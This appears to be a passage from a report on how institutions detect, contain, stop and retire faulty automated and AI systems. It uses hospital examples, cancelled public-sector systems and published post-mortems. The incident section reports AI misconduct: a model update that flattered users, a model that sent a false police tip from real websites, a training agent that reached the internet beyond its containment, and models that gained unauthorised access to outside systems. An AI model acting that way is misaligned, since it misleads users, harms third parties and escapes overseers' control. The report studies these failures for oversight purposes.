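| Judge severity | The senior nurse on duty treats it as a risk to life | Written severity levels, and authority to apply them at night |
| Contain | Staff stop relying on the score | Authority to stop or restrict it, and a switch that someone has tried |
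| Switch to the fallback | Nurses chart vital signs by hand | Paper charts, and enough staff who can use them |
| Trace who was affected | An analyst lists the patients whose risk the score understated | Every score, stored with the patient, time and model version |
| Tell them | A doctor explains the error to patients or families | Contact details, and a named person who may disclose errors |
| Put it right | Doctors re-examine patients still at risk, and the hospital considers compensation | Authority to reopen decisions and spend money |
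| Change the system | The analyst removes the double correction | A log of all changes, and an owner and a date for each repair |

Staff rarely complete the steps in this order. They should usually contain a dangerous fault before they know its cause, and they may have to notify patients in several rounds as the tracing continues.

Large developers have similar plans. OpenAI's response plan for safety incidents accepts reports from automated monitoring, employees and users, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Response teams then assess the cause, scope and impact, and contain the problem. A deployer must also keep its own work going, so it needs a fallback.

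### Stopping the harm

A single missed patient doesn't prove that the score is faulty, because some patients with a correctly low score will deteriorate anyway. The log of pages is better evidence because it covers many patients. Among the ten patients in the earlier table, the proper scores triggered four pages and the halved ones only two, so the nightly number of pages would have dropped sharply after the update. Having one place to report problems also makes a pattern easier to see. If a doctor tells the ward manager, a nurse emails the IT department and a colleague rings the vendor, each recipient hears of only one odd case.

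Written severity levels let someone on duty act without a meeting. A hospital could assign the top level to any fault that might cause death or lasting injury, and allow the senior nurse to stop the system immediately. A fault that only wastes staff time could wait until the next working day.

Switching the whole system off is the simplest way to contain a fault, but it isn't always the safest. The halved scores still triggered pages for the two highest-scoring patients, I and J, and the team would have lost those pages with the score off. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% would have restored exactly the right pages, but nobody on the ward at night knew that every score had been halved. Until someone knows what the fault is, a sensible default is to keep answering the pages and check by hand every patient the score doesn't flag. An agency that decides benefit claims might instead hold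 back all refusals for a few days, because a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong refusal.

Whoever has permission to stop the system also needs a way to do it, such as a password, or the vendor's emergency number if only the vendor can switch it off. The hospital should test switching the system off at a quiet time, before a failure makes it necessary. The test would reveal whether other work has come to depend on the score, as the bed managers' staffing plans did.

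The fallback needs enough people. If an agency's system sorts 500 applications a day and a caseworker can sort 25, doing all of the system's work by hand would take 20 caseworkers. With only five, the agency would sort 125 applications a day and its backlog would grow by 375 a day, so it has to decide in advance which applications go first.

### Finding the people affected

Tracing depends on stored data more than any other step does. If the hospital has kept every score, it can list the patients who should have triggered a page since the update but didn't. These are the patients whose halved score was at least 10% but below 20%, G and H in the earlier table. If the hospital stored only the pages it sent, it couldn't list them, because a missed page leaves no record.

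The hospital then has to tell the patients or their families, the staff who relied on the scores, and the vendor, whose other customers may be affected by the same fault. The law may set a deadline for some of these reports. An agency whose chatbot gave wrong legal advice, as New York City's did, can warn only the users it can identify.

Remedying the harm from a system failure requires authority to spend money and change past decisions, which the person who finds the errors usually lacks. An analyst who discovers 40 wrongly refused applications can't reopen any of them alone, so the agency needs to decide in advance who can.

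The hospital's analyst can make the direct repair in a few minutes by removing the old correction. A rule that staff must compare a vendor's new version with the old one before switching it on would also catch other faults. Broader repairs like this are easy to postpone once the emergency is over, so the post-mortem should name a person and a date for each.

### How errors add up

The number of people a fault harms depends heavily on how long it lasts. A simple estimate is

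errors = decisions a day × added error rate × days until stopped

The added error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong only because of the fault. If an agency makes 500 decisions a day and a fault adds errors in 2% of them, it makes ten extra errors a day:

- stopped after 65 days: 500 × 0.02 × 65 = 650 errors
- stopped after 8 days: 500 × 0.02 × 8 = 80 errors

Ordinary monitoring schedules can produce both figures. Suppose outcome labels take five weeks to arrive and the agency reviews them every 30 days. In the worst case, the labels for the first bad decisions arrive just after a review, and the agency sees them 65 days after the fault began. If the agency also checks telemetry weekly and takes a day to act, it responds within eight days, provided the fault shows up in the telemetry.

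A longer exposure also makes the errors harder to trace. The 650 errors are spread among 32,500 decisions, and the 80 among 4,000. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check each decision, reviewing the longer exposure takes about 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's work. Reviewing the shorter one takes about 330 hours, or roughly two months. Good records can greatly reduce this work. If staff can tell from the logs that the fault affected only applications missing a certain field, and a tenth of applications are missing it, the longer review would take only about 270 hours.

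The number of days until a faulty system is stopped is the sum of the time to notice the fault, the time to decide what to do and the time to carry out the stop. Published post-mortems suggest that carrying out the stop seldom takes the longest.

### How long real failures lasted

A failure of ordinary software, with no AI involved, cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. That summer, its staff installed a new order-routing program on only seven of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, a setting meant for the new program activated an abandoned one on the eighth server. The abandoned program kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones were complete. In about 45 minutes, the firm made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

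The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that, before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. The firm had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run the abandoned program too. A rollback can therefore spread a fault if the earlier version is incompatible with other changes made since.

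OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in spring 2025 went better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a GPT-4o update on 25 April that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after widespread reports of the problem, according to VentureBeat (2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by the next day and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The problem arose partly because OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' instant "thumbs up" ratings.

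Three days is quick, but the fault was easy to see in conversation, and a very large number of people were using the model. A hospital with 30 users of a summarising tool would probably wait longer for the first complaint. The rollback also couldn't undo the advice people had already received, and OpenAI mentions mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks.

Less visible faults last longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. The three faults overlapped. According to InfoQ (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers, one corrupted the output of certain servers, and one came from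 a hidden error in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. Each had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the causes had been identified and countermeasures were in place on 12 September, 38 days after the earliest fault began on 5 August.

The routing fault also shows a weakness of the exposure formula, which assumes a constant error rate. The fault first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a change on 29 August raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. An institution sending that model 500 requests a day would have had about 96 misrouted, on average, in the first 24 days (500 × 0.008 × 24), and up to 480 in the six days before the fix on 4 September (500 × 0.16 × 6). The number of bad answers would have been lower, because 16% was a peak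 and a misrouted request could still get a good answer. The average is also a poor guide to any one user's experience, because after one misrouted request, a user's later ones were likely to go to the same wrong servers, so some users had many bad answers and others none.

Seven months later the company had a similar problem with its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints to three changes:

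- **A lower default for how long the model reasons**, in force from 4 March to 7 April (34 days). Users complained soon afterwards, but Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find.
- **A faulty cost-saving measure**, from 26 March to 10 April (15 days). The tool was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but it went on clearing it at every turn.
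- **An instruction to write shorter answers**, from 16 to 20 April (4 days). It had passed several weeks of internal tests, until a broader set of tests found a 3% drop in performance.

Complaints came early, so most of the 34 days went to making a decision, while most of the 15 days went to finding the cause. The faulty measure had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. A deployer's fixed test set might also have missed it, because test cases rarely include an hour's break. Specific examples from users led the company to the faults. A hospital gives its vendor this kind of evidence when staff can report a bad answer with one click and attach the conversation.

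Sometimes the people affected by a failure have no way to notice it. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out sample tasks on real web pages in a test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was listed as spam. It had never reached investigators. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't known about the tip for more than two months.

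The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic describes their real-world impact as minimal and says it notified every government agency involved. The police department hadn't deployed the model and could not have switched it off. Its only useful record was its archive of tips, which let staff check within days what had happened to this one.

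The opposite happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when a failure was detected quickly but stopped slowly. An AI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that should not have had access to it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from outside, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

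| Failure | Time to notice | Total time until stopped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Emails before trading began, which nobody acted on | About 45 minutes of trading | Old code left on one server |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | At most 3 days | About 4 days | Too much weight on instant ratings |
| Claude faults, 2025 | About 3 weeks | Up to 38 days | Three faults in servers and software |
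| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Varied | 34, 15 and 4 days | Three changes to the product |
| False police tip, 2026 | More than 2 months | Over after one action | A test ran on real websites |
| OpenAI training agent, 2026 | 12 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes | A gap in containment, then a failed automatic stop |

The six cases aren't fully comparable and are too few to average, but a lack of technical means to stop the system didn't cause a delay of weeks in any of them.

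### What a fast stop can do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks the models running across the company's research computers. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it breaks down itself.

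In September, if the person who acknowledged the alert had ordered a halt at once and it had worked as described, the agent would have run for about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes. Speed would have mattered even more at Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute on average, or about $6 million every 35 seconds.

But a fast stop doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a failure. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, and about three weeks passed before anyone started to investigate the Claude faults of 2025. Once the model had sent the false tip, there was nothing left to stop. The only protection against a single harmful action is a check beforehand, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent submits a form to an outside body.

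Stopping a faulty system very quickly has little benefit for many institutions. Suppose the agency with 500 decisions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, cuts the time to carry out a stop from two and a half hours to 35 seconds. The faulty system then makes about 52 fewer decisions, which avoids about one extra error. Noticing the fault after 8 days instead of 65 avoids 570 extra errors. An agency with a limited budget should spend it on monitoring first and accept a stop that takes an hour, unless its system sends payments or does something else that is hard to reverse.

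OpenAI's choice to stop the output when the control system fails doesn't transfer directly to a hospital, because patients can't wait until morning as a research job can. If the deterioration score shuts off at night without an alert, nurses who are used to waiting for its pages may assume their patients are stable. An automatic stop is safe on a ward only if it also alerts the staff and they are ready to use the fallback.

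### What post-mortems leave out

Most post-mortems come from the organisation at fault, which decides what to include and how to describe it. Knight Capital is the exception among these cases, because its regulator could demand internal records. A firm writing about itself might well have left out 97 unread emails. In its April 2026 account, Anthropic writes that "we never intentionally degrade our models", although one of the three changes was a deliberate reduction in reasoning that its own tests had linked to slightly less capable answers. The company can reply that it changed a setting in the product and not the model, but a user would hardly notice the distinction. In the October report, it withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to protect their systems. That is a good reason, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the cases.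 They can partly check the false tip, because the police made their own statement.

A more serious gap is that unnoticed failures get no post-mortem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a failure can stay hidden. In July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. In August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as severe. If staff hadn't been preparing records for METR, the fourth case might have remained unknown. A hospital or agency that keeps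 no such records couldn't search them for failures it had missed.

Hidden failures also make response times look better than they are. Suppose an institution has ten faults in a year. Staff notice six of them, after 20 days on average, and write a post-mortem for each. The other four are still unnoticed at the end of the year, after 180 days on average. The post-mortems give an average of 20 days to notice a fault, but the ten faults together have already gone unnoticed for an average of 84 days.

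Institutions can't easily fill this gap by learning from others, because organisations share little information about incidents. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor them. But a hospital can measure its own response with drills. It could send a month of false data to its monitoring screen, but not to the wards, with missing blood results rising from 5% to 20%, and count the days until someone raises the alarm. It could also ask the night shift to switch off a test copy of the score and find last week's patients with scores between 10% and 20%. If the staff on duty can't find the password or the stored scores, the hospital learns this without harming a patient.

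## What do cancelled public-sector systems show?

Much of what outsiders know about failing AI in public agencies comes from systems the agencies cancelled. These cases would support the claim that an institution shouldn't deploy what it can't maintain if the systems failed because nobody could monitor or correct them. But if the systems were unsound or unlawful from the start, the cases are better evidence of what to check before launch.

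### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand et al., 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab compiled the list by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents between February and September 2020. They counted any technical system that assists or replaces human decision-makers, so the list includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as trained models. Thirty-two of the systems were used in policing and the law, and 12 in welfare and fraud detection. The only one in health was an electronic records programme in Victoria, Australia.

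Public bodies stopped 31 of the systems after deployment, nine after a pilot, and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, often on police use of facial recognition. Systems that were never in use can't have failed for lack of maintenance, so only about half of the cases are relevant here.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The government's own doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
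| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The vendor withdrew the system | 3 |

Each system can appear under several factors, with an average of 2.4. Maintenance isn't one of the factors, because Redden and colleagues didn't code for it. Some maintenance failures may be counted under effectiveness, which covers systems that got worse over time as well as those that never worked, and others may be counted under procurement. In Indiana, a contract tied the state to a benefits system that didn't work as promised, and the state and its vendor went to court. An agency in that position lacks the authority to stop a system, but the table doesn't show how many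 of the six procurement cases were like this.

Of the 31 cancellations after launch, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge, so the two groups overlap by at least four cases. Agencies often seem to have needed outside pressure to stop a running system. However, the media figure partly reflects the method, because the team found many of its cases in news reports. A failing system that an agency switched off quietly would have been much harder to find.

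### New York's MyCity chatbot

A later case shows in more detail how an agency can monitor a faulty system and still keep it running. In September 2023, New York City launched an AI chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was part of MyCity, an online portal meant to bring city services together.

In March 2024, journalists reported that New York City's AI chatbot was advising people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), following its answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers. The chatbot also got the minimum wage wrong and said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

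The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said it would improve, and officials added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. They corrected some answers and seem to have limited the questions it would accept. In March 2025, they extended it from business rules to city services in general.

The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* on 30 December 2025. It found that the chatbot still answered inconsistently. Auditors asked twice whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Changing the word order, or typing "nyc" instead of "NYC", could also change the response. The chatbot left 23 of 48 questions that it should have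 been able to answer unanswered, including one about who the mayor was.

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, monitored it through weekly staff reports and let users rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. The reports for July and August 2025 listed several high-priority problems, including inaccurate answers. But the office and the auditors disagreed about how to interpret the numbers.

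Users asked more than 2,200 questions in those two months and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors divided 50 by 70 and reported 71% negative feedback. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. Annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, so 71% likely overstates dissatisfaction, while the office's figure counts everyone who didn't leave one as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because users might approve of a wrong answer, as an employer might when told that taking tips is legal.

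The office and the auditors also disagreed about accuracy. The office claimed more than 95%, but it counted only the prompts it had recorded. When the auditors counted all the questions asked in August, they got 84.8% to 92.7%. With about 1,100 questions a month, 95% accuracy would leave about 55 poor answers, and the auditors' range would leave about 80 to 170. Some of these would be refusals to answer, which do less harm than wrong advice. To separate the two, someone who knows city law would have had to check a random sample of answers.

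Better figures might not have changed the outcome, because the office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The chatbot therefore never had to pass a test to stay online. The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for flaws. It said it already did this and provided a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it as a possible saving to help close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the news reports. By 4 February 2026, about 22 months after journalists first reported the illegal advice, the city had taken the chatbot down. The city directed visitors to its main website, which had been available as a fallback throughout.

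The city spent more than $100 million on the whole MyCity portal, through about 50 vendors. Building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, and The Markup could not establish what its upkeep cost. The office had meant to build MyCity with its own staff but turned to vendors because it had too few. It told the New York City Comptroller that a larger in-house technical team would help.

### What failed in four older cases

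Redden and colleagues also wrote 12 detailed case studies. Four of them differ in what went wrong and in who noticed.

| System | In use | Main fault | Who pressed for change or decided to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 to September 2015, for automatic fraud findings | A false assumption about earnings, and no human check | Claimants, lawyers, journalists and federal officials |
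| Robodebt, Australia | 2016 to November 2019 | A similar assumption, and no lawful basis | Those affected, campaigners and legal aid lawyers |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | 2015 to 2017 | Poor records and impossible probabilities | The child welfare department that used it |
| Early Help Profiling System, Hackney | 2015 to 2019, as a pilot | Too little usable data | The council itself |

MiDAS handled unemployment benefits in Michigan and checked claimants for fraud. Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers reported them quarterly, and the system averaged the employers' figures over the whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and correctly reported no earnings for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000.

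The system then sent a notice to the claimant's account with the agency, not to her personal email address. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could automatically demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. In most cases between 2013 and 2015, no person reviewed any step. State auditors later found about 40,000 false fraud cases and an error rate of 93%. They also found that the agency ignored 96% of the people who called it.

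The idea behind MiDAS was wrong from the start because many claimants had irregular work. Retraining would not have helped, since the damage came from a fixed rule that worked as its designers intended. The agency also lacked a way to correct errors, and the correction was incomplete even after it stopped the automatic findings. In March 2020, the director of a workers' rights clinic told state senators that the agency was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged.

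Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2016, its welfare agency compared the income people had reported with averages based on tax data, and stopped having staff check the mismatches. Debt notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Recipients had to prove a notice wrong, sometimes with payslips from seven years earlier. Almost 400,000 people paid 470,000 debts they didn't owe, worth A$721 million in total.

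Robodebt was also unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt of about A$2,500 was unlawful because it was based on averaged income. A monitoring team that measured only accuracy could have missed this, since even a debt of the right size would have lacked a lawful basis. The department had run a pilot, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, later criticised it for not checking whether the scheme was legal.

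The Illinois child welfare department used Rapid Safety Feedback to estimate which children were in danger. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that the system gave 369 children under ten a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury" within two years. An analyst could have checked on the first day whether these predictions were plausible by comparing the total predicted deaths and injuries with the numbers from earlier years.

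The department's records were also poor. In two cases where children died, they contained many data entry errors, and the system didn't link investigations of a child to those of siblings. This is the closest of the four cases to a maintenance failure, because someone has to keep records accurate for as long as a model uses them. But Redden and colleagues don't say the records got worse after the system arrived, so the errors may have been there from the start.

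Hackney, a London borough, tested a system that combined school, health and housing data and sent social workers a monthly list of up to 20 families who might need help. In 2018 there were reports that its alerts had led to support for 400 families, but the council ended the pilot in 2019 because the data were more limited than it had expected and their quality varied too much to justify further investment. Redden and colleagues found little information about the decision, but the council seems to have made it internally. If so, Hackney was able to judge that its own system wasn't good enough and stop it, which Michigan couldn't do. This took Hackney about four years, during which the council didn't tell families that it was using their data.

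### How institutions come to stop

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) built timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms in public services and business. In 24 cases, at least one organisation abandoned the system. They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat. Critics discover a system or its harms, diagnose the problem, publicise it and discuss it with the owner. The owner decides whether to repair or abandon the system. In the last phase, which they call death, the owner moves away from the system and the people harmed by it seek redress.

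In an institution with good monitoring, staff would find and diagnose problems themselves. Outsiders are slower because they lack access. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed formula would change home care, although the state was in a much better position to do that work.

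Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, sometimes very quickly once a problem became public. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Cases that went through the courts took much longer. Arkansas used an algorithm that cut the home care hours of disabled people, and three years passed before a court decision ended it. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers for the people affected spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts.

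Dependence on a system also delays the decision to cancel it. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems built into an agency's routine work. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's need for care, officials had to find a replacement quickly, for instance by training human assessors. An agency without a fallback therefore has a practical reason to defend a faulty system. New York did not have this reason to defend its chatbot, because other city websites already covered the same subjects.

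Some owners repair their systems, which can work if the purpose is sound. After outside researchers found flaws in Epic's sepsis model, the company released a second version with different inputs and a different target, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Michigan and Australia could also have kept their systems and put a person back in charge of each finding. Australia would still have had to stop relying on averaged income alone, because checking would not have made that lawful.

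### Would monitoring have prevented the harm?

MiDAS produced about 40,000 false accusations in two years, or roughly 1,700 a month. Suppose a caseworker had checked ten randomly chosen fraud findings in the first month. With an error rate of 93%, about nine would have been wrong. If the agency had needed until the end of the third month to confirm the problem and stop, MiDAS would already have produced about 5,000 false accusations. Monitoring could have spared the other 35,000 or so people. A similar check of ten past claims before launch might have spared everyone, but Redden and colleagues found no mention of any such trial.

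Police in the English West Midlands found the faults in a predictive tool by testing it before use. They had helped develop it to predict who would commit gun or knife crime, and its developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%. Tests found accuracy of 14% to 19% for the West Midlands and 9% to 18% for West Yorkshire, partly because of a coding flaw. Repairs raised the best results to 38% and 51%, respectively. The police ethics committee rejected further development in August 2020, and no officer ever used the tool in active policing.

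In Australia and Michigan, the agencies might have ignored monitoring results anyway. The Ombudsman published a critical report on Robodebt in April 2017, but the government kept using averaged income for another two and a half years. Michigan's agency had a financial reason to continue, because its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $68.8 million in September 2014. More analysts or better data would probably have helped little in either case, because the people with the authority to stop the system wanted to keep it. An institution in that position needs someone outside the programme, such as an auditor, who can order a halt.

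None of these systems clearly worked well at first and then drifted, so the cancelled cases provide very little evidence about drift, the main reason to monitor a clinical model. They are better evidence of the need for two other parts of maintenance capacity: a way to find and correct individual errors, and the authority to stop the system. There is a strong case for having both before launching a system that accuses people of fraud, because each month of delay in Michigan meant about 1,700 more false accusations.

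### Cases that never become public

Even this conclusion rests on a selected sample. In a hypothetical case, 100 systems are in agencies that monitor them and 100 are in agencies that don't, with 20 faulty systems in each group. The agencies that monitor find all 20 faulty systems, repair ten and cancel ten. The others cancel only the five that journalists expose. A list of cancelled systems would then contain ten monitored systems and five unmonitored ones, and a careless reader might conclude that monitoring makes systems fail. The list would omit the 15 faulty systems still in use.

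The reasons for cancelling a system also look different from inside an organisation. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents, most of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these cases and a shortage of resources in four. They then surveyed people who develop or oversee AI systems and collected 17 cases, including five in which the organisation carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped. Of the 17 cases, ethical concerns played a part in three and a shortage of resources in nine.

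A shortage of resources was a factor in 4% of the public cases and 53% of the survey cases. The difference is large enough to suggest that public records miss many resource problems, such as unfilled posts, which are much harder for journalists to see than a wrongful fraud charge. But the survey figure doesn't mean that half of all abandoned systems fail for lack of maintenance. The survey was small, its respondents volunteered, and many of their projects ended before deployment. The resource category also includes the cost of building a system and cases where buying one turned out to be cheaper.

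Two of the cases relate more directly to maintenance. An Italian audit called an algorithm that handled teachers' transfers "a bombastic, redundant and non-maintenance-oriented system". Chappidi and Singh attribute its end to a lack of technical expertise, which left nobody able to evaluate it. In the survey, one respondent's organisation had abandoned a chatbot for public assistance applications at the deployment stage, and might return to it with "better employee bandwidth". If staff shortages were a main reason for abandoning it, that organisation did roughly what the strong claim requires.

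To find out whether maintenance makes a difference, researchers would need to compare systems that agencies do and don't maintain, including those still in use. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, and by 2022 cities such as Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York had them. For this comparison, a register would also have to record who maintains each system and keep the entry after the system is no longer in use.

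## How should a system be retired?

Some public-sector systems were cancelled because a court ruled against them, and New York's MyCity chatbot went offline after a new mayor looked for savings. An agency that has to stop a system on someone else's timetable may have no replacement ready and no list of the people it affected. Planning for retirement starts much earlier, when the institution writes down the reasons that would justify withdrawing a system and names who can act on each. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a withdrawal protocol that begins with these criteria and a signed authorisation, to prevent "silent abandonment", in which a system stops running but nobody deals with what it leaves behind.

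### When to retire a system, and who decides

| Trigger | Example at the hypothetical hospital | Who needs the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Performance below a set limit | The score misses too many patients even after recalibration | The senior doctor responsible for the score |
| No remaining benefit | Nurses already know about nearly every patient it flags | The manager who pays for it |
| Loss of vendor support | The vendor announces the end of the product | The head of IT, with a budget for a replacement |
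| Change in law or purpose | Bed managers plan staffing with scores that nobody tested for that use | A legal officer outside the team that runs the score |

The institution has to set the performance limit before the system starts to fail, because staff who have defended a system for three years can usually find a reason to excuse another bad month. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommends defining "failure" in advance, with a stated range of acceptable performance and a plan for safe removal. The limit should depend on how well the ward would do without the score.

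A lack of benefit is easier to miss because nothing breaks and no alarm goes off. Impact reviews, such as those in the framework by Keyes and colleagues, can reveal it. When the law changes, the team that runs an accurate and popular system has little incentive to stop it, so the legal officer must be able to order a halt over the team's objections.

All of these people decide whether to withdraw the score permanently. The senior nurse on duty can still suspend it at night without asking any of them.

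### Retiring the deterioration score

If the hospital decides to retire its score in three months, it first has to find everything that uses the score. IT staff can list the programs that read it, such as the paging system, the bed managers' staffing sheet and perhaps another model that takes the score as an input, but not the people who copy numbers from a screen by hand. The hospital will find some of these people through interviews, and more by turning the score off for a trial day with extra nurses on the ward. Frimpong also suggests comparing written procedures from before and after the withdrawal. A procedure that requires staff to call the team at a score of 20% is dangerous once there is no score.

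Restoring the fallback requires nurses who can work from paper charts, as well as the charts themselves. If a fifth of the nurses leave each year, then after three years of using the score, about half of those on the ward (1 − 0.8³ = 49%) will never have worked there without it. Frimpong's test is whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. The hospital can check this by having nurses chart vital signs by hand for a few weeks, while the score still pages the team as a backup, and counting the patients whom only the score caught.

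Old scores remain in patients' records after the software is retired. A doctor who sees last year's score of 15% may treat it as a fact about the patient, and an analyst may use it to train the next model. The hospital should therefore remove the scores from working screens and keep them out of later decisions. But it can't delete them all, because a patient or a family may complain years later. It should keep them in a separate archive with restricted access, along with each case's inputs, the model version, the threshold at the time and what staff did. If the system uses a hosted language model, the hospital must save the model's answers while the system is in use, since it can't run the model again after the provider retires it.

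The vendor may hold patient data too. The contract should state whether the vendor will return or delete the data, by what date, and whether that includes copies it used to develop other products. The hospital should get written confirmation from the vendor before making the last payment.

Staff on every shift need to know the date of the switch-off, so that night nurses don't rely on pages that have stopped. Patients need to know if the score affected their care and they can still challenge the result. Frimpong also proposes that the institution name an officer responsible for any problems that remain after the withdrawal.

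Institutions have reason to resist this much documentation, because a signed account of what went wrong and who is responsible could help anyone who sues them. Frimpong acknowledges that few would adopt the protocol voluntarily. The protocol is more likely to work if large buyers or regulators require it and the law gives honest reports some protection, as it does in aviation.

### Why harm can outlast a system

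The work people do to supply a system with data can still affect decisions after the system is retired. In 2020, UK exam boards cancelled their A-level exams, which students take in more than 160 countries, because of the pandemic. Teachers instead estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, based partly on each school's past results. One board, Cambridge International, released the adjusted grades on 11 August. After worldwide protests, it withdrew them on 17 August and promised that no student would get a grade below their teacher's estimate.

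Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh about these events. All the students' grades had risen or stayed the same after the reversal. But teachers had ranked the students only because the algorithm couldn't handle ties, and the ranking had influenced the grades they gave. Every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking, yet nobody regraded the students from scratch.

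The researchers had prompted the teachers to think about this effect, and without a second round of grading nobody knows how many grades it changed. Still, the mechanism is plausible and could work the same way elsewhere. A hospital that introduced a nursing form only to supply data for a score should decide, when it retires the score, whether the form still has a use.

Past decisions are a larger source of lasting harm. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned a system already in use, the owner did not reconsider the system's decisions. As far as they could tell, employers didn't look again at rejected résumés, and agencies didn't reopen closed child welfare investigations. Idaho was an exception because a legal settlement guaranteed people their original home care budgets. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds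 of others in a similar position got nothing.

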